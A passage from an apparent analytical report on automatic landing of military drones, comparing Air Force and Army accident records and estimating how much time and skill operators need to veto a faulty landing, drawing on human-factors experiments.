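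Christian's *No Robot in the Loop Here!*, a post on a defence blog, gives the corrected figures. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in Class A mishaps. The Pentagon attributed 36 per cent of these losses to human error, often involving problems with the ground station. It also said that about 15 per cent "of the total" had been destroyed during landing, which could mean 15 per cent of the 195 aircraft bought or of the 65 lost. Other statements from the same week help to clarify which total was meant.

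| Statement | Calculation | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of the aircraft lost | 15% of 65 | about 10 |
| Roughly half of the human-error losses happened in landing | half of 36% of 65 | about 12 |
| Automatic landing would have prevented about a sixth of the losses | one sixth of 65 | about 11 |
| 15% of the aircraft bought | 15% of 195 | about 29 |

Stars and Stripes attributes the second statement to a defence official, and Defense Daily quotes the third from Young. Both fit the 65 losses and are far from 29, so the 15 per cent almost certainly refers to the aircraft lost. Route Fifty also reports the 15 per cent as a share of the accidents.

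Automatic landing could therefore have saved at most about 10 to 12 Predators in fifteen years, or 5 to 6 per cent of those bought. The number would have been lower, because some landing losses may have had mechanical causes and an automatic system would also have had accidents. Defense Daily's report that the lack of automatic landing had contributed to the loss of a third of the fleet "to crash landings" was wrong, because most of the losses happened in other phases of flight.

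Young put the price of a Predator at $3 million to $4 million, so the 10 to 12 aircraft were worth $30 million to $48 million. Spread over 195 aircraft, that is roughly $150,000 to $250,000 per aircraft. A landing system that cost more than this per aircraft would not have paid for itself through saved aircraft alone, although it might have saved money on training and staff.

Improving the ground stations was another option. Young expected automatic landing and better ground stations together to reduce losses by 25 per cent, or about 16 of the 65. If automatic landing could have saved no more than 12, better ground stations would have had to save at least four. Williams describes several faults in these stations. Pilots needed about seven seconds to switch off the autopilot because they had to go through four menus, and the key sequence for the lights was almost the same as the one for cutting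 the engine. With better controls, manual landing could therefore be safer than the accident record suggests.

### How far the two services can be compared

The Air Force also had arguments in its favor. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that no automatic landing system was yet available for the Predator and that Global Hawk's was too heavy for it. The Pentagon had also told the service to focus on getting as many surveillance aircraft as possible to Iraq and Afghanistan. A separate report in the magazine noted that the Pentagon spokesman had no data to compare the Predator with the Army's aircraft, so no published figures supported Young's claim about the Army.

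The Sky Warrior would have been the best match for the Predator, but the Army did not expect it to be ready for combat until about 2013, so the Predator was compared with the Shadow, a very different aircraft. The Shadow weighed 330 pounds and the Predator 2,250. The Shadow stayed within radio range of its control station, flew for four or five hours and stopped with the help of a cable. The Predator could stay up for more than 24 hours, with one crew handing control to another by satellite during the flight.

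Accident categories also distort the comparison. Damage to a Predator's landing gear and sensors could exceed $1 million, which made the accident Class A, but a whole Shadow cost $325,000, so losing one fell below that threshold. The Army also counted any destroyed aircraft as Class A, but it at first classified its unmanned aircraft as vehicles, so this rule did not cover them. Only three of the 56 accidents that Manning and colleagues studied were Class A. Analysts also disagreed about the causes of the Predator's accidents. Nullmeyer and colleagues cite estimates of human error that range from 16 per cent in a Pentagon reliability study to 67 per cent in Williams's review.

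Aircraft also tend to become safer as a service gains experience with them. The Predator's rate of Class A mishaps fell from 23 per 100,000 flying hours in 1997–2003 to less than 11 in 2004–2006, although pilots still landed it manually. The F-16, a crewed fighter, had similar rates in its early years. Jaussi and Hoffmann therefore argue for comparing aircraft at the same total flying hours. They criticize an earlier comparison between the Predator, which had flown about 140,000 hours, and the A-10, a crewed attack aircraft that had flown more than 4 million.

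The most serious problem is that the services publish accident rates per flying hour, but a comparison of landing methods needs rates per landing. Suppose two aircraft each crash once in every 5,000 landings, and one flies for 20 hours at a time and the other for 4. In 100,000 hours, the first lands 5,000 times and crashes once, while the second lands 25,000 times and crashes five times. The second aircraft's hourly rate is five times as high, although its landings are equally safe. Rates per hour therefore make a short-range aircraft like the Shadow seem less safe at landing than it is.

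If its flights averaged 15 hours, the Predator had at most roughly one serious landing accident per 1,000 landings in 2004–2006. Figures in Nullmeyer and colleagues imply that it flew at least 136,000 hours in those years, when all the Class A landing accidents occurred. At 15 hours per flight, that is about 9,000 landings. More than two thirds of the 30 mishaps began en route, which leaves at most nine for landing. Shorter flights would mean more landings and a lower rate.

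No equally good figure exists for the Shadow. Russ Walker, a vice president at its manufacturer, AAI, told Route Fifty in 2009 that the aircraft had flown over 100,000 missions with TALS and had "very few landing incidents" caused by the system. At the Predator's maximum rate, 100,000 landings would produce about 100 serious accidents, so Walker's account suggests that automatic landing was safer in the 2000s, but not by how much. He was also speaking from memory about a product his company sold, and he counted only incidents that TALS itself had caused.

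### Automatic landing on the Reaper and Gray Eagle

The Air Force eventually adopted automatic landing. It first landed a Reaper automatically on 7 August 2018, according to ASDNews' *USAF Completes 1st Auto-Land Using MQ-9 Block 5* (2018). FlightGlobal reported that the manufacturer, General Atomics, had already supplied automatic landing for other aircraft, including the Army's Gray Eagle (formerly the Sky Warrior). Testing on the Reaper ended in October 2020 and included landings in heavy crosswinds and after a lost link, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*. An operational attack squadron first used the system in August 2021, according to Bernard's *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability*.

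By then the Air Force had another reason to want automatic landing. A Reaper that relied on a local landing crew could land only where that crew and its equipment were waiting. In July 2021, a test squadron showed that a crew in Nevada could divert a Reaper to an airfield that had neither, according to Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that 10 people and a pallet and a half of equipment could now support a deployment that once needed about 55 maintainers and a ground station. The system flies the landing, but the Air Force still requires a human crew to ensure safety. Satellite delay, which had made manual landing from a distance difficult, matters much less when the computer on the aircraft steers.

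Manual flying remains useful in emergencies. When a Reaper lost power in the Middle East, its crew flew it remotely for nearly ten minutes before making a forced landing (White, 2026, *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*). An organisation that buys automatic landing and stops training its crews to fly manually would need another way to handle such a failure.

Accident rates are now far below those of the early Predator, but automatic landing explains little of the change. The rate for the Air Force's unmanned aircraft had already fallen to 3.58 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours in fiscal year 2016, two years before the Reaper's first automatic landing. In fiscal year 2023, after squadrons had begun using the system, the rate was 2.91, the highest since 2016, and six Reapers were destroyed, according to Air Force Times (2024). These rates cover every phase of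 flight, so more engine failures could hide an improvement in landing. The threshold for a Class A mishap has also risen from $1 million to $2.5 million, which lowers the rate even if flights are no safer.

More recent figures are better but less specific. In 2025 the Air Force had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade across all aircraft, and by late May 2026 its rate for the year was the lowest of the decade (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*, 2026). The service's public mishap data for the Reaper end in 2021 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*, 2025), just as the squadrons were starting to land automatically. Heavy Reaper losses are now part of a debate in Congress over the aircraft's replacement (Stassis, *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future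 plans to divest*, 2026), but those losses include aircraft shot down in war, so the total doesn't show how safe landings are.

Human error continued to cause mishaps in the Army's later record, even after landing had been automated. Koch (2021), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, reports that the Army attributed 40 per cent of Shadow mishaps from 2019 to 2021 to human error, up from 17 per cent in the previous three years. The Shadow landed automatically throughout, so the landing method cannot explain the rise. For the Gray Eagle, human error accounted for an average of 41 per cent of mishaps over five years. All of Koch's examples of human error occurred before or during take-off or involved how crews had set up the aircraft. One crew did not load the terrain data and flew into the ground, and another entered the wrong lost-link settings, after which the aircraft ran out of fuel. Crews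 no longer have to perform the flare when landing is automatic, but the system still depends on what they enter beforehand.

The newest military aircraft do not yet have a record long enough to judge. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets intended to accompany crewed fighters, first flew in 2025 and are far short of the 100,000 flying hours at which Jaussi and Hoffmann begin their comparisons. Even a perfect early record would be weak evidence of safety. An aircraft that crashed once in every 100 landings on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing its first 300 without an accident. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 accident-free landings. A buyer would also need to know how many landings the aircraft has made with the current version of its software. Barrow reports in *“Software Roadshow”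 paves way for MQ-9 modernization* that the Reaper's automatic landing software received improvements in 2025.

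## Finding the last moment at which a veto can work

A veto prevents harm only if the aircraft responds to it in time. Data about the fault has to reach the operator's screen. The operator has to notice the fault, decide to abort and press the button. The command then has to reach the aircraft, and the aircraft has to stop descending. A designer can write this as a time budget:

screen delay + noticing + deciding + pressing + command delay + aircraft response < time left before the harm

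If the left side is larger, nobody can stop the landing, even with an abort button at the control station. The harm is usually a touchdown in the wrong place or at the wrong speed, but the aircraft can also hit something earlier, such as a tree on the approach. Because an aircraft on a fixed slope loses height at a steady rate, the budget also gives the lowest height at which a fault can appear and still leave time for a veto.

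### Watchkeeper's final approach in seconds

In still air, Watchkeeper flies its final approach at 55 knots, or 28.3 metres per second. On a three-degree slope it sinks at 28.3 × sin 3°, about 1.5 metres per second. From the final approach point, 1,200 metres from touchdown and about 56 metres up, it takes 42 seconds to touch down. At a height of 7 metres it halves its slope and sinks at about 0.74 metres per second, so the last 7 metres take about nine seconds.

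The height an aircraft loses while breaking off a landing depends on its engine, weight and controls. If Watchkeeper needed one second to respond to the command and then pulled up at a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, it would lose about 0.7 metres in the first second and 0.3 metres in the pull-up. The command would have to arrive when the aircraft was at least 1 metre above the runway, about 1.4 seconds before touchdown.

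### How long the link takes

AURA Network Systems' *Unmanned Aircraft Systems' Use of Command and Control (C2) Link Relay* describes a test in North Dakota in which engineers sent recorded speech between a pilot station and a drone, over the kind of direct radio link that carries commands. They timed the signal with satellite-synchronised clocks at each end. It took 152 milliseconds on average to reach the drone and 170 to come back, and the engineers estimated that 99 per cent of signals would arrive within 175 milliseconds on the way out and 193 on the way back. The industry standard, DO-377B, allows an average of 198. A direct link therefore takes up about a third of a second, there and back, of the time available for a veto.

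Satellite links vary much more. uAvionix's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in Challenging Terrain Leveraging Path and Link Diversity* (2024) reports tests in which a Cessna carried three drone radios over a lake and mountains in Montana. These are the delays from aircraft to ground:

| Link | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| Direct C-band radio | 25 milliseconds on average |
| Starlink satellite | Under 100 milliseconds when stable, with many spikes |
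| LTE mobile network | About 1 second, with spikes above 15 seconds |
| L-band satellite (earlier tests) | Over 1 second on average, often 5 to 10 seconds |

A stable Starlink connection was faster than AURA's direct radio, but a slow L-band link could use up all of Watchkeeper's last nine seconds before the operator saw anything.

A link's reliability figures can leave out gaps that matter in a landing. uAvionix counted a link as available if any data had arrived in the previous 15 seconds. By that measure, the three links together were available 99.98 per cent of the time, but Watchkeeper can descend the last 15 metres in less than 15 seconds. The software that chose between the links also ignored delay, and on one flight it switched to LTE when the satellite link appeared to be faster.

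If the operator vetoes a landing by taking over the controls, the link delay affects every correction they make, whereas an abort command is delayed only once. Rehder, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of communication delays on pilot workload and performance in RPAS landings*, asked 18 Brazilian Air Force pilots to steer a simulated aircraft towards a landing with a two-second delay, chosen to represent a satellite link. The pilots' reported workload correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.42), so an operator's sense of how well they are coping is a poor guide to whether it is safe to take over through such a link.

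### How long operators take

Experiments on avoiding other aircraft measure how long pilots take to respond to an alarm by sending a command. Monk, Keeler and colleagues (2020), in *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL*, tested 16 serving military drone pilots on a simulated Reaper. When a collision threatened, the software filled in an escape manoeuvre and the pilot clicked "Send". Responses took 2.89 seconds on average, and 97 per cent took less than five. Responses to further alerts in the same encounter, when the pilot was already paying attention, still averaged 2.68 seconds. In an earlier trial without pre-filled commands, average responses ranged from about four seconds to nine, depending on the manoeuvre. Pilots took about 17 seconds to respond to less urgent alerts, which gave them time to consult air traffic control first.

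*Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance* (Monk, Fern and colleagues, 2018) timed 15 pilots who entered the avoidance manoeuvre themselves. Faced with an urgent threat, those who got a spoken warning and a red symbol began to act after 3.05 seconds and sent the command after 8.06. Those who got only a lower-level caution began after 5.95 seconds and sent it after 12.64. In both groups, entering the command took longer than starting to respond, so a simpler control could save more time than a better alarm.

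Operators could respond more slowly to landing faults than the pilots in these experiments responded to threats. The pilots met several threats in every 45-minute session, whereas an operator may supervise hundreds of good landings before a bad one. Marchbank, in *The unseen hand*, quotes the human factors researcher Alan Hobbs on the risk that an emergency will startle operators after a quiet flight. When the AR5's engines stopped near Lydd, 17 seconds passed before the external pilot began to level the wings. On the other hand, an operator on final approach with a finger on the abort button has less to do than a pilot who must find and click a box on a screen.

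### The lowest useful height

The table combines these measurements with Watchkeeper's descent and the assumed 1 metre of height loss. Each figure is the lowest height at which an alarm-triggering fault can appear and still leave time for an abort. The link delays cover both directions and assume that commands take as long to go up as data takes to come down.

| Operator's response | Direct radio or stable Starlink (0.2–0.3 s) | LTE or average L-band satellite (2 s) | Slow L-band satellite (10 s) |
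|---|---|---|---|
| One click, average (2.89 s) | 3 m | 5 m | 14 m |
| One click, long enough for 97% of responses (5 s) | 5 m | 6 m | 17 m |
| Command to enter, full warning, average (8.06 s) | 7 m | 10 m | 22 m |
| Command to enter, caution only, average (12.64 s) | 14 m | 17 m | 29 m |

With a direct link, a clear alarm and a one-press abort, the limit is therefore about 5 metres, or a little under seven seconds before touchdown. An abort at that height has no safety margin, because the wheels would almost touch the runway. Designers should not rely on the rows that use averages, since many operators will be slower than average. If no alarm sounds and the operator takes 17 seconds, as at Lydd, the limit rises to about 21 metres even with a direct link.

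### Slow faults and sudden faults

A fault that builds up slowly can leave the operator plenty of time. Suppose Watchkeeper starts to drift sideways at half a metre per second at the final approach point, and its automatic check on sideways deviation is overridden. At touchdown it would be 21 metres off the centreline, on the grass beside a runway 30 metres wide. If an alarm sounds when the aircraft is 5 metres off, the operator has 32 seconds left, enough for every combination in the table. If it sounds only at 15 metres, 12 seconds remain, too few for an operator who gets only a caution. If the designer sets the alarm threshold too high, a slow fault can leave the operator as little time as a sudden one.

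Near the ground, a sudden fault can leave no time for a veto. A gust that pushes the aircraft sideways at 3 metres per second from a height of 4 metres also puts it on the grass. By the time the aircraft is 5 metres off the centreline, less than four seconds remain, and even an average one-click abort over a direct link would come too late.

Some faults also make the aircraft descend faster. When a Watchkeeper wrongly registered a landing in October 2014, it pitched its nose down. An aircraft that starts to sink at 7 metres per second from a height of 10 metres hits the ground in under a second and a half. Calculations of the time available for a veto therefore have to use the descent rate that the fault causes. Only an onboard check can respond quickly enough, and ideally it would prevent the false signal from moving the controls.

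### Wind, vertical descent and low batteries

A headwind slows the aircraft over the ground and gives the operator more time to veto the landing. Watchkeeper takes 42 seconds to fly the last 1,200 metres in still air, 58 seconds with a 15-knot headwind and 36 seconds with a 10-knot tailwind.

A crosswind has less effect on the total time, but it moves a risky manoeuvre close to the ground. In a direct crosswind of 15 knots, Watchkeeper must point its nose about 16 degrees into the wind, and it straightens up only after the semi-flare at 7 metres. If it straightens up badly, the operator has at most about nine seconds to notice and abort. An abort over a direct link with a five-second response takes nearly seven seconds, so the error has to become obvious in less than three. An error is hard to recognise that quickly because the video picture swings sideways even when the manoeuvre goes well.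 A strict crosswind limit applied before the approach is therefore more dependable than a veto in the last few metres.

A small multirotor that descends vertically at half a metre per second is easier to stop. With the same direct link, five-second response and assumptions about the aircraft, it needs about 3 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second, it needs about 15 metres. After a veto it can hover, but if its motors stop at a height of 10 metres, it falls to the ground in about 1.4 seconds.

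A low battery can make a veto useless while the aircraft is still high up. Suppose a multirotor has two minutes of power left and needs 40 seconds to land. It can hover for at most 80 seconds while the operator thinks, and less if it has to keep a reserve. The operator can still stop the descent, but can't send the aircraft to a landing site 90 seconds away, because the battery would run out before it landed. Fuel sets the same kind of deadline for a fixed-wing aircraft. The control station should therefore show how long each alternative remains possible as well as how much power or fuel is left.

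### Setting a decision height and asking for consent

Pilots of crewed aircraft approaching in poor visibility must go around if they cannot see the runway or its lights by a set decision height. The equivalent for an automatic landing with veto is the height by which the operator must have finished judging the approach. The designer should set this height for a slow link and a slow operator, then add a margin. For Watchkeeper with a two-second link delay and only a caution, the table gives 17 metres, which a cautious designer might raise to 30. At that height, the aircraft has about 25 seconds before touchdown. In a collision-avoidance simulation described by NASA (2020), most failures to keep a safe distance happened when pilots had less than 25 seconds of warning. Landing is a different task, so this comparison is only a rough check.

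The abort button can keep working below the decision height, but the safety case should not depend on it. The X-47B's designers did depend on a late abort, which only the deck officer could command in the last three and a half seconds. Pilots in the Reaper simulator took almost that long on average to make a one-click response, and the jet also needs time to respond. The late abort could work only if the deck officer, watching the aircraft with the switch in hand, reacted much faster than those pilots did.

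If the designer wants the operator to make a considered decision, the system has to ask for consent early. A request at Watchkeeper's final approach point would leave 42 seconds. If the operator did not answer within 20 seconds, the aircraft could go around from about 26 metres up. That deadline would allow enough time for an operator who took 17 seconds, as the Reaper pilots did with less urgent alerts. A shorter deadline would allow an earlier go-around, but slow answers would then cause more unnecessary go-arounds. A request at 7 metres would leave too little time to check anything, and the operator would probably either approve out of habit or miss the deadline.

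### Warnings that save time

A warning must come before the last useful moment and make clear that the operator should act at once. In the 2018 experiment, Monk and colleagues found that pilots with only a caution tried to consult air traffic control before avoiding 76 per cent of urgent threats. Adding a spoken warning cut this to 42 per cent, and adding a red symbol as well cut it to 12 per cent. Pilots with both failed to keep a safe distance in 15.5 per cent of urgent encounters, compared with 40.8 per cent with only the spoken warning. But two pilots who each had one poor session caused many of the failures in the spoken-warning group, so the symbol's safety benefit is less certain than its effect on consultation.

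Limiting the operator's choices also saves time. EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2*, a document on changes to European standards for all-weather operations, reproduces a rule for crewed aircraft. Once the autopilot is established on final approach, the rule allows only one change to the flight path, an automatic go-around. A landing veto that follows the same principle needs only one button.

In *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2020), the pilots in the Reaper simulator accepted pre-filled commands, but most objected to letting the system carry out the escape manoeuvre by itself. They wanted to be able to prevent an undesirable manoeuvre. A designer can respect that preference while the operator has time to act. If a fault leaves two seconds to respond, requiring the operator's approval would in practice prevent the abort.

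### When the link fails during the landing

A short signal delay and a lost link look the same at first, so the aircraft has to wait before declaring the link lost. If it waits 15 seconds and then aborts, a Watchkeeper that loses its link below about 17 metres will touch down before it can climb away. A two-second wait lowers that height to between 2 and 3 metres, but brief dropouts will then cause unnecessary go-arounds.

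One reasonable default is to go around if the link fails above the decision height and to land if it fails below. Below that height the designer was not relying on the operator to intervene, so losing the link removes little protection. The aircraft must be able to land without help from the ground, which Watchkeeper can do using satellite navigation, as the Defence Safety Authority notes. The default should also account for the time the aircraft waits before declaring the link lost, because if the link fails just above the decision height, the aircraft will be below it by then.

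The test for a lost link also has to detect a control station that has stopped working. Marchbank describes how a Global Hawk crashed near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota in August 2021 after its control station froze. The aircraft had a programmed procedure for returning to base, but the radio link was still up and the pilot did not cut it, so the aircraft did not descend as the procedure required. It arrived too high, attempted a missed approach and flew into the ground north of the base. If the control station sent a regular signal that stopped whenever its controls stopped working, the aircraft could detect such a failure and start its lost-link procedure without waiting for the operator to cut the link.

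## Judging whether operators will stop the right landings

An operator who has enough time to veto a landing can still make the wrong decision. The operator may allow a landing that then goes wrong (a missed veto) or stop one that would have gone well (a false veto). Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because an operator who aborts at the slightest doubt will allow few bad landings but stop many good ones.

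To judge a veto, a buyer needs to know how often operators make each type of error. Experiments offer only indirect evidence, because most of the experiments on supervision use tasks other than landing, such as checking targets or guiding a ground robot, and in most of the landing experiments the human and the software steer together.

### Consent and exception in simulated missions

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Participants controlled simulated unmanned aircraft in a target-finding task, and the researchers varied the accuracy of the software that advised them. Participants performed clearly better under consent than under manual control or exception. They also had better situation awareness under consent than under exception, meaning they better understood what was happening, what it meant and what would come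 next. In 2004 Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues again found that participants performed worse under exception than under consent, and that their workload was higher.

The higher workload is surprising, because management by exception requires fewer actions from the operator. One possible explanation is that management by consent makes the operator look at each action before it happens. Under management by exception, an operator who falls behind has to simultaneously work out what the system is doing and decide whether to stop it.

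In another simulation, one person supervised four highly autonomous aircraft attacking targets under time pressure. Operators scored best on several measures under exception, but they also showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's decisions without checking them properly. Airline pilots have generally preferred consent, but they preferred exception when the workload was high or time was short, as it is near the end of a landing.

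These tasks resemble a landing veto only in how the operator supervises the automation. On MIIIRO, a simulator often used in this research, an aircraft photographs vehicles on the ground and software marks the suspected threats. Under consent, each picture waits for the operator's decision. Under exception, in one version of the task, the computer processes the picture after 15 seconds unless the operator steps in, and a hold button restarts the 15 seconds. An operator can't gain extra time this way when a fixed-wing aircraft is on final approach. The marking software in that version was also only 80 per cent reliable, so its frequent errors reminded operators to check it. A landing system that unreliable would never enter service, so operators of landing systems will see far fewer errors.

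### Stepping in too early or missing the problem

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied when people decide to interrupt a machine. Their 27 participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. In each one, the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route. Participants could intervene once per run by giving the robot a new point to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, so any differences in timing came from the participants.

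The researchers then continued each simulation and compared how much of the tunnel the robot explored after the intervention with how much it explored when left alone. A landing trial needs the same comparison, because nobody can call a veto false without knowing how the landing would have ended.

The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 participants with intermediate experience and the five with substantial experience. On average, the robot explored no more after a novice stepped in than it did alone, and some novice interventions made it explore less. The two more experienced groups improved on the robot's own performance.

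In one of the four tunnel systems, however, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants corrected this choice. The others either intervened before the robot needed help or overlooked its mistake. In another run, an experienced participant intervened and later said that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

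Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Among the 19 who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, the experienced group 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2. An operating organisation therefore can't identify who will use a veto well by asking operators how confident they are.

The experienced participants did well partly because they gave the robot time to solve its own problems. In a tunnel this loses only a few seconds, but waiting as long on final approach could use up all the time the operator has for a veto. Every run also contained a problem, unlike most landings.

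Mary Cummings, who studies how people supervise automation, described another small experiment at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). It compared manual control of an Army unmanned aircraft with supervisory control, in which a computer carries out the operator's instructions. Supervisory control helped in normal conditions. In a simulated accident it could slow operators down, but they did no worse than under manual control. The result is a reason to expect operators to veto slowly in unfamiliar situations, but not to return to manual landing.

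### Experiments with assisted landings

Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, tested landings with a real drone. The 28 participants stood 11 metres from the middle of a group of nine platforms, each half a metre square, and from there the drone's distance was hard to judge. Each person made ten landings alone and ten with help from a program that used two cameras on the drone. The program estimated which platform the pilot was heading for, and the drone flew at the average of the velocities commanded by the pilot and the program.

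Participants landed successfully in 51.4 per cent of attempts without assistance and 98.2 per cent with it. With the assistant, novices did as well as experienced pilots. But participants took more risks in later assisted landings. They flew faster and descended more aggressively, and some described themselves as "reckless". Their average landing error grew from 8 centimetres in the earlier assisted landings to 11 in the last four, whereas their unassisted landings improved with practice.

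Four of the five failed assisted landings also came within a participant's last four. This is weaker evidence than the growing error because there were so few failures. If failures were equally likely at every stage, at least four of the five would fall in the last four landings about 9 per cent of the time. Even so, the experiment suggests that people can start to rely on a landing system after fewer than ten good landings.

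About a fifth of participants complained that they could not tell what the program was doing, and a similar number suggested sounds or visual signals to show when the drone was above a platform or when the program was acting. Another 18 per cent disliked the automatic touchdown and wanted to adjust the drone's position near the platform. An operator with a veto also needs to know what the program is doing, because someone who doesn't know which spot the system has chosen can't stop it from landing on the wrong one.

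*Learning to Assist Drone Landings* (2020) reports on an earlier, simulated version of the task, in which assistance tripled the success rate of the 33 participants. When the program correctly identified the intended platform, 93 per cent of landings succeeded. But it sometimes acted aggressively on a wrong guess about the platform, which Backman and colleagues later gave as one reason why participants had not trusted it more. A veto is well suited to this kind of failure because the operator knows which platform is intended, while the program has to guess.

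*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares real drone flights controlled jointly by a human and a program with flights controlled by the program alone. The pairs landed successfully more often, but they also crashed more often. Both rates can rise because some flights end in neither a landing nor a crash. Only four people took part, and the paper describes its evidence as mainly anecdotal. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a human's contribution only by the number of successful landings.

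The human steered throughout all three experiments, so the results show how people and software land together, but not how well an operator who is only watching would use a veto.

### Software and pilot on the same helicopter

*Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, analyses tests of an arrangement closer to an operator veto. Software on a UH-1 helicopter chose a landing site and landed there, while a safety pilot on board monitored it and could take over. The researchers used the pilot's judgement as the standard for the software's choices.

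In the first six flights, at a Marine Corps base in Virginia, the testers arranged the obstacles. The software made 33 landings, and the pilot aborted none of them for safety reasons. When someone drove a golf cart into the landing area, the software broke off the approach by itself. Fifteen more flights followed at Twentynine Palms, a base in the California desert, where Marines chose the landing areas. The software made 46 landings there, again without a safety abort.

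The pilot did take over for other reasons. In Virginia, the software picked one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground, although both met its programmed requirements. It stopped searching once it found an acceptable site, even if a better one was nearby. In California, it treated the sandbags marking the intended landing spot as an obstacle and selected another site. It also rejected usable sites because of small shrubs and tumbleweeds, some of which the helicopter's downwash would have blown away. In one such case, the pilot had to land manually to deliver water.

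Costello and colleagues concluded that none of the software's decisions would have been unsafe. The pilot's interventions therefore prevented no failures if a failed landing means only a crash, but some were useful if it also means landing away from the people who need the water. An organisation has to define a failed landing before it counts missed and false vetoes.

There were also too few tests to measure rare failures well. Even if all 79 landings would have succeeded without the pilot, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4 per cent. The same test pilot flew every time, sitting in the helicopter with a direct view of the ground. A remote operator with a narrow video picture would probably notice less.

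### How reliable automation affects its supervisors

Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, told the same 2018 workshop that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to know critical information and be able to take over. She said decades of research support this, according to the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018).

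Her earlier work suggests several reasons. People check a system less carefully when it has rarely gone wrong, and they find monitoring demanding even when nothing happens. They also understand the situation less fully when they watch than when they do the task themselves. Automation can remove useful feedback, and people learn to ignore warnings after frequent false alarms.

More reliable automation can still be safer when its operators are less attentive. Suppose that a system fails in 100 of every 100,000 landings and its operators stop 60 of these, leaving 40 failures. An improved system fails in only 10, and its less attentive operators stop 3, leaving 7. The improved system is much safer even though its operators stop 30% of failures instead of 60%. Endsley's finding is a reason not to assume that operators will catch the same share of failures after every upgrade.

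Better displays can reduce the problem. Endsley pointed out that multiple cameras and a wider field of view had improved the control of unmanned aircraft. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (*Drones*, 2025) cites an experiment by Roth and colleagues on displays that show what an automated system is doing. These displays improved situation awareness on one of two standard tests but not on the other, possibly because the second mainly measures how confident people are in their own awareness. A display trial should therefore test whether operators know the aircraft's height, position and next action, not just whether they feel informed.

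Operators who see a problem may still fail to solve it. In *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, Janisch (2026) ran three simulations in which airport tower controllers supervised an automated system that directed drones. The final version of the display highlighted where drones would conflict with crewed aircraft. This helped controllers detect conflicts, but they did not always resolve them, and several aircraft came too close to one another.

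Controllers who redirected individual drones had the most trouble. Those who closed whole areas to drones in advance appeared to be safer overall, though the drones flew less efficiently. The task was not landing, but the finding is another reason to set a crosswind limit before the approach.

Giving operators an active task may also help. The *Drones* study cites research in which situation awareness improved when operators cooperated with the system, confirmed its decisions and received feedback. Amy Pritchett of Pennsylvania State University told the 2018 workshop that people make better-informed decisions when they stay involved, and that whoever is responsible for a decision should have hands-on awareness of the situation.

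The operator's task has to provide useful evidence. In 2018, a Watchkeeper crew read out the landing stages but still missed the abort alert. A better task might be to compare the displayed height with an independent source, or to confirm at a set height that the picture shows the correct runway and that it is clear. In training, operators can also practise with failures they would otherwise almost never see. The robot experiment suggests that experience helps, but its experienced group had only five people and participants were not randomly assigned to training.

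The *Drones* study's data cannot settle the dispute. Two pilots aged 41 and 43 made 16 flights within visual line of sight and three highly autonomous flights beyond it, all on medical delivery routes in New York State. Observers used a four-point scale to rate how well the pilots monitored each flight.

The aircraft deviated about 71 per cent less from its route on the autonomous flights than on the others. The pilots' awareness scores were all at the top of the scale, slightly better than on the other flights, but their scores for monitoring the route were about 5 per cent lower. Autonomy may not explain these differences, because the autonomous flights followed straight lines in lighter headwinds and the others flew large loops in more wind. With only three autonomous flights, the study also had little chance of detecting a real change in the pilots' performance. It did not test landings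 or stage failures, so the high awareness scores do not show that the pilots would have stopped a bad landing.

Histon and Glussich (2010), in *Human / automation interaction accidents*, reviewed 16 airliner approach and landing accidents in which professional crews lost control of mature automation after poor decisions. They looked for crew errors and the underlying conditions that made those errors more likely, and compared both with earlier findings on unmanned aircraft. In many of the accidents, common human weaknesses contributed directly to the loss of control.

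The review shows that professional training does not eliminate these errors, but it can't show how common they are. Histon and Glussich selected accidents that involved poor decisions, so their sample excludes landings that a crew rescued. A buyer would underestimate the value of human intervention by looking only at such accidents and overestimate it by looking only at rescues.

### When a veto reduces the expected loss

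A simple calculation shows how missed and false vetoes affect the value of a veto. It compares the expected loss per landing, meaning the average over a large number of landings, with and without the veto. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that an automatic landing fails if nobody intervenes.
- h is the share of failing landings that the operator stops.
- f is the share of good landings that the operator stops.
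- C is the loss from a failed landing.
- g is the expected loss from an intervention.

If the system can abort by itself, p should include only the failures that its own checks would miss. Otherwise, the operator gets credit for stopping landings that the computer would have stopped anyway. The loss g includes the fuel and time for another approach and the chance that the intervention itself causes a crash, as cutting the engine did in the 2018 Watchkeeper accident.

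Without a veto, the expected loss is p·C. With one, it has three parts:

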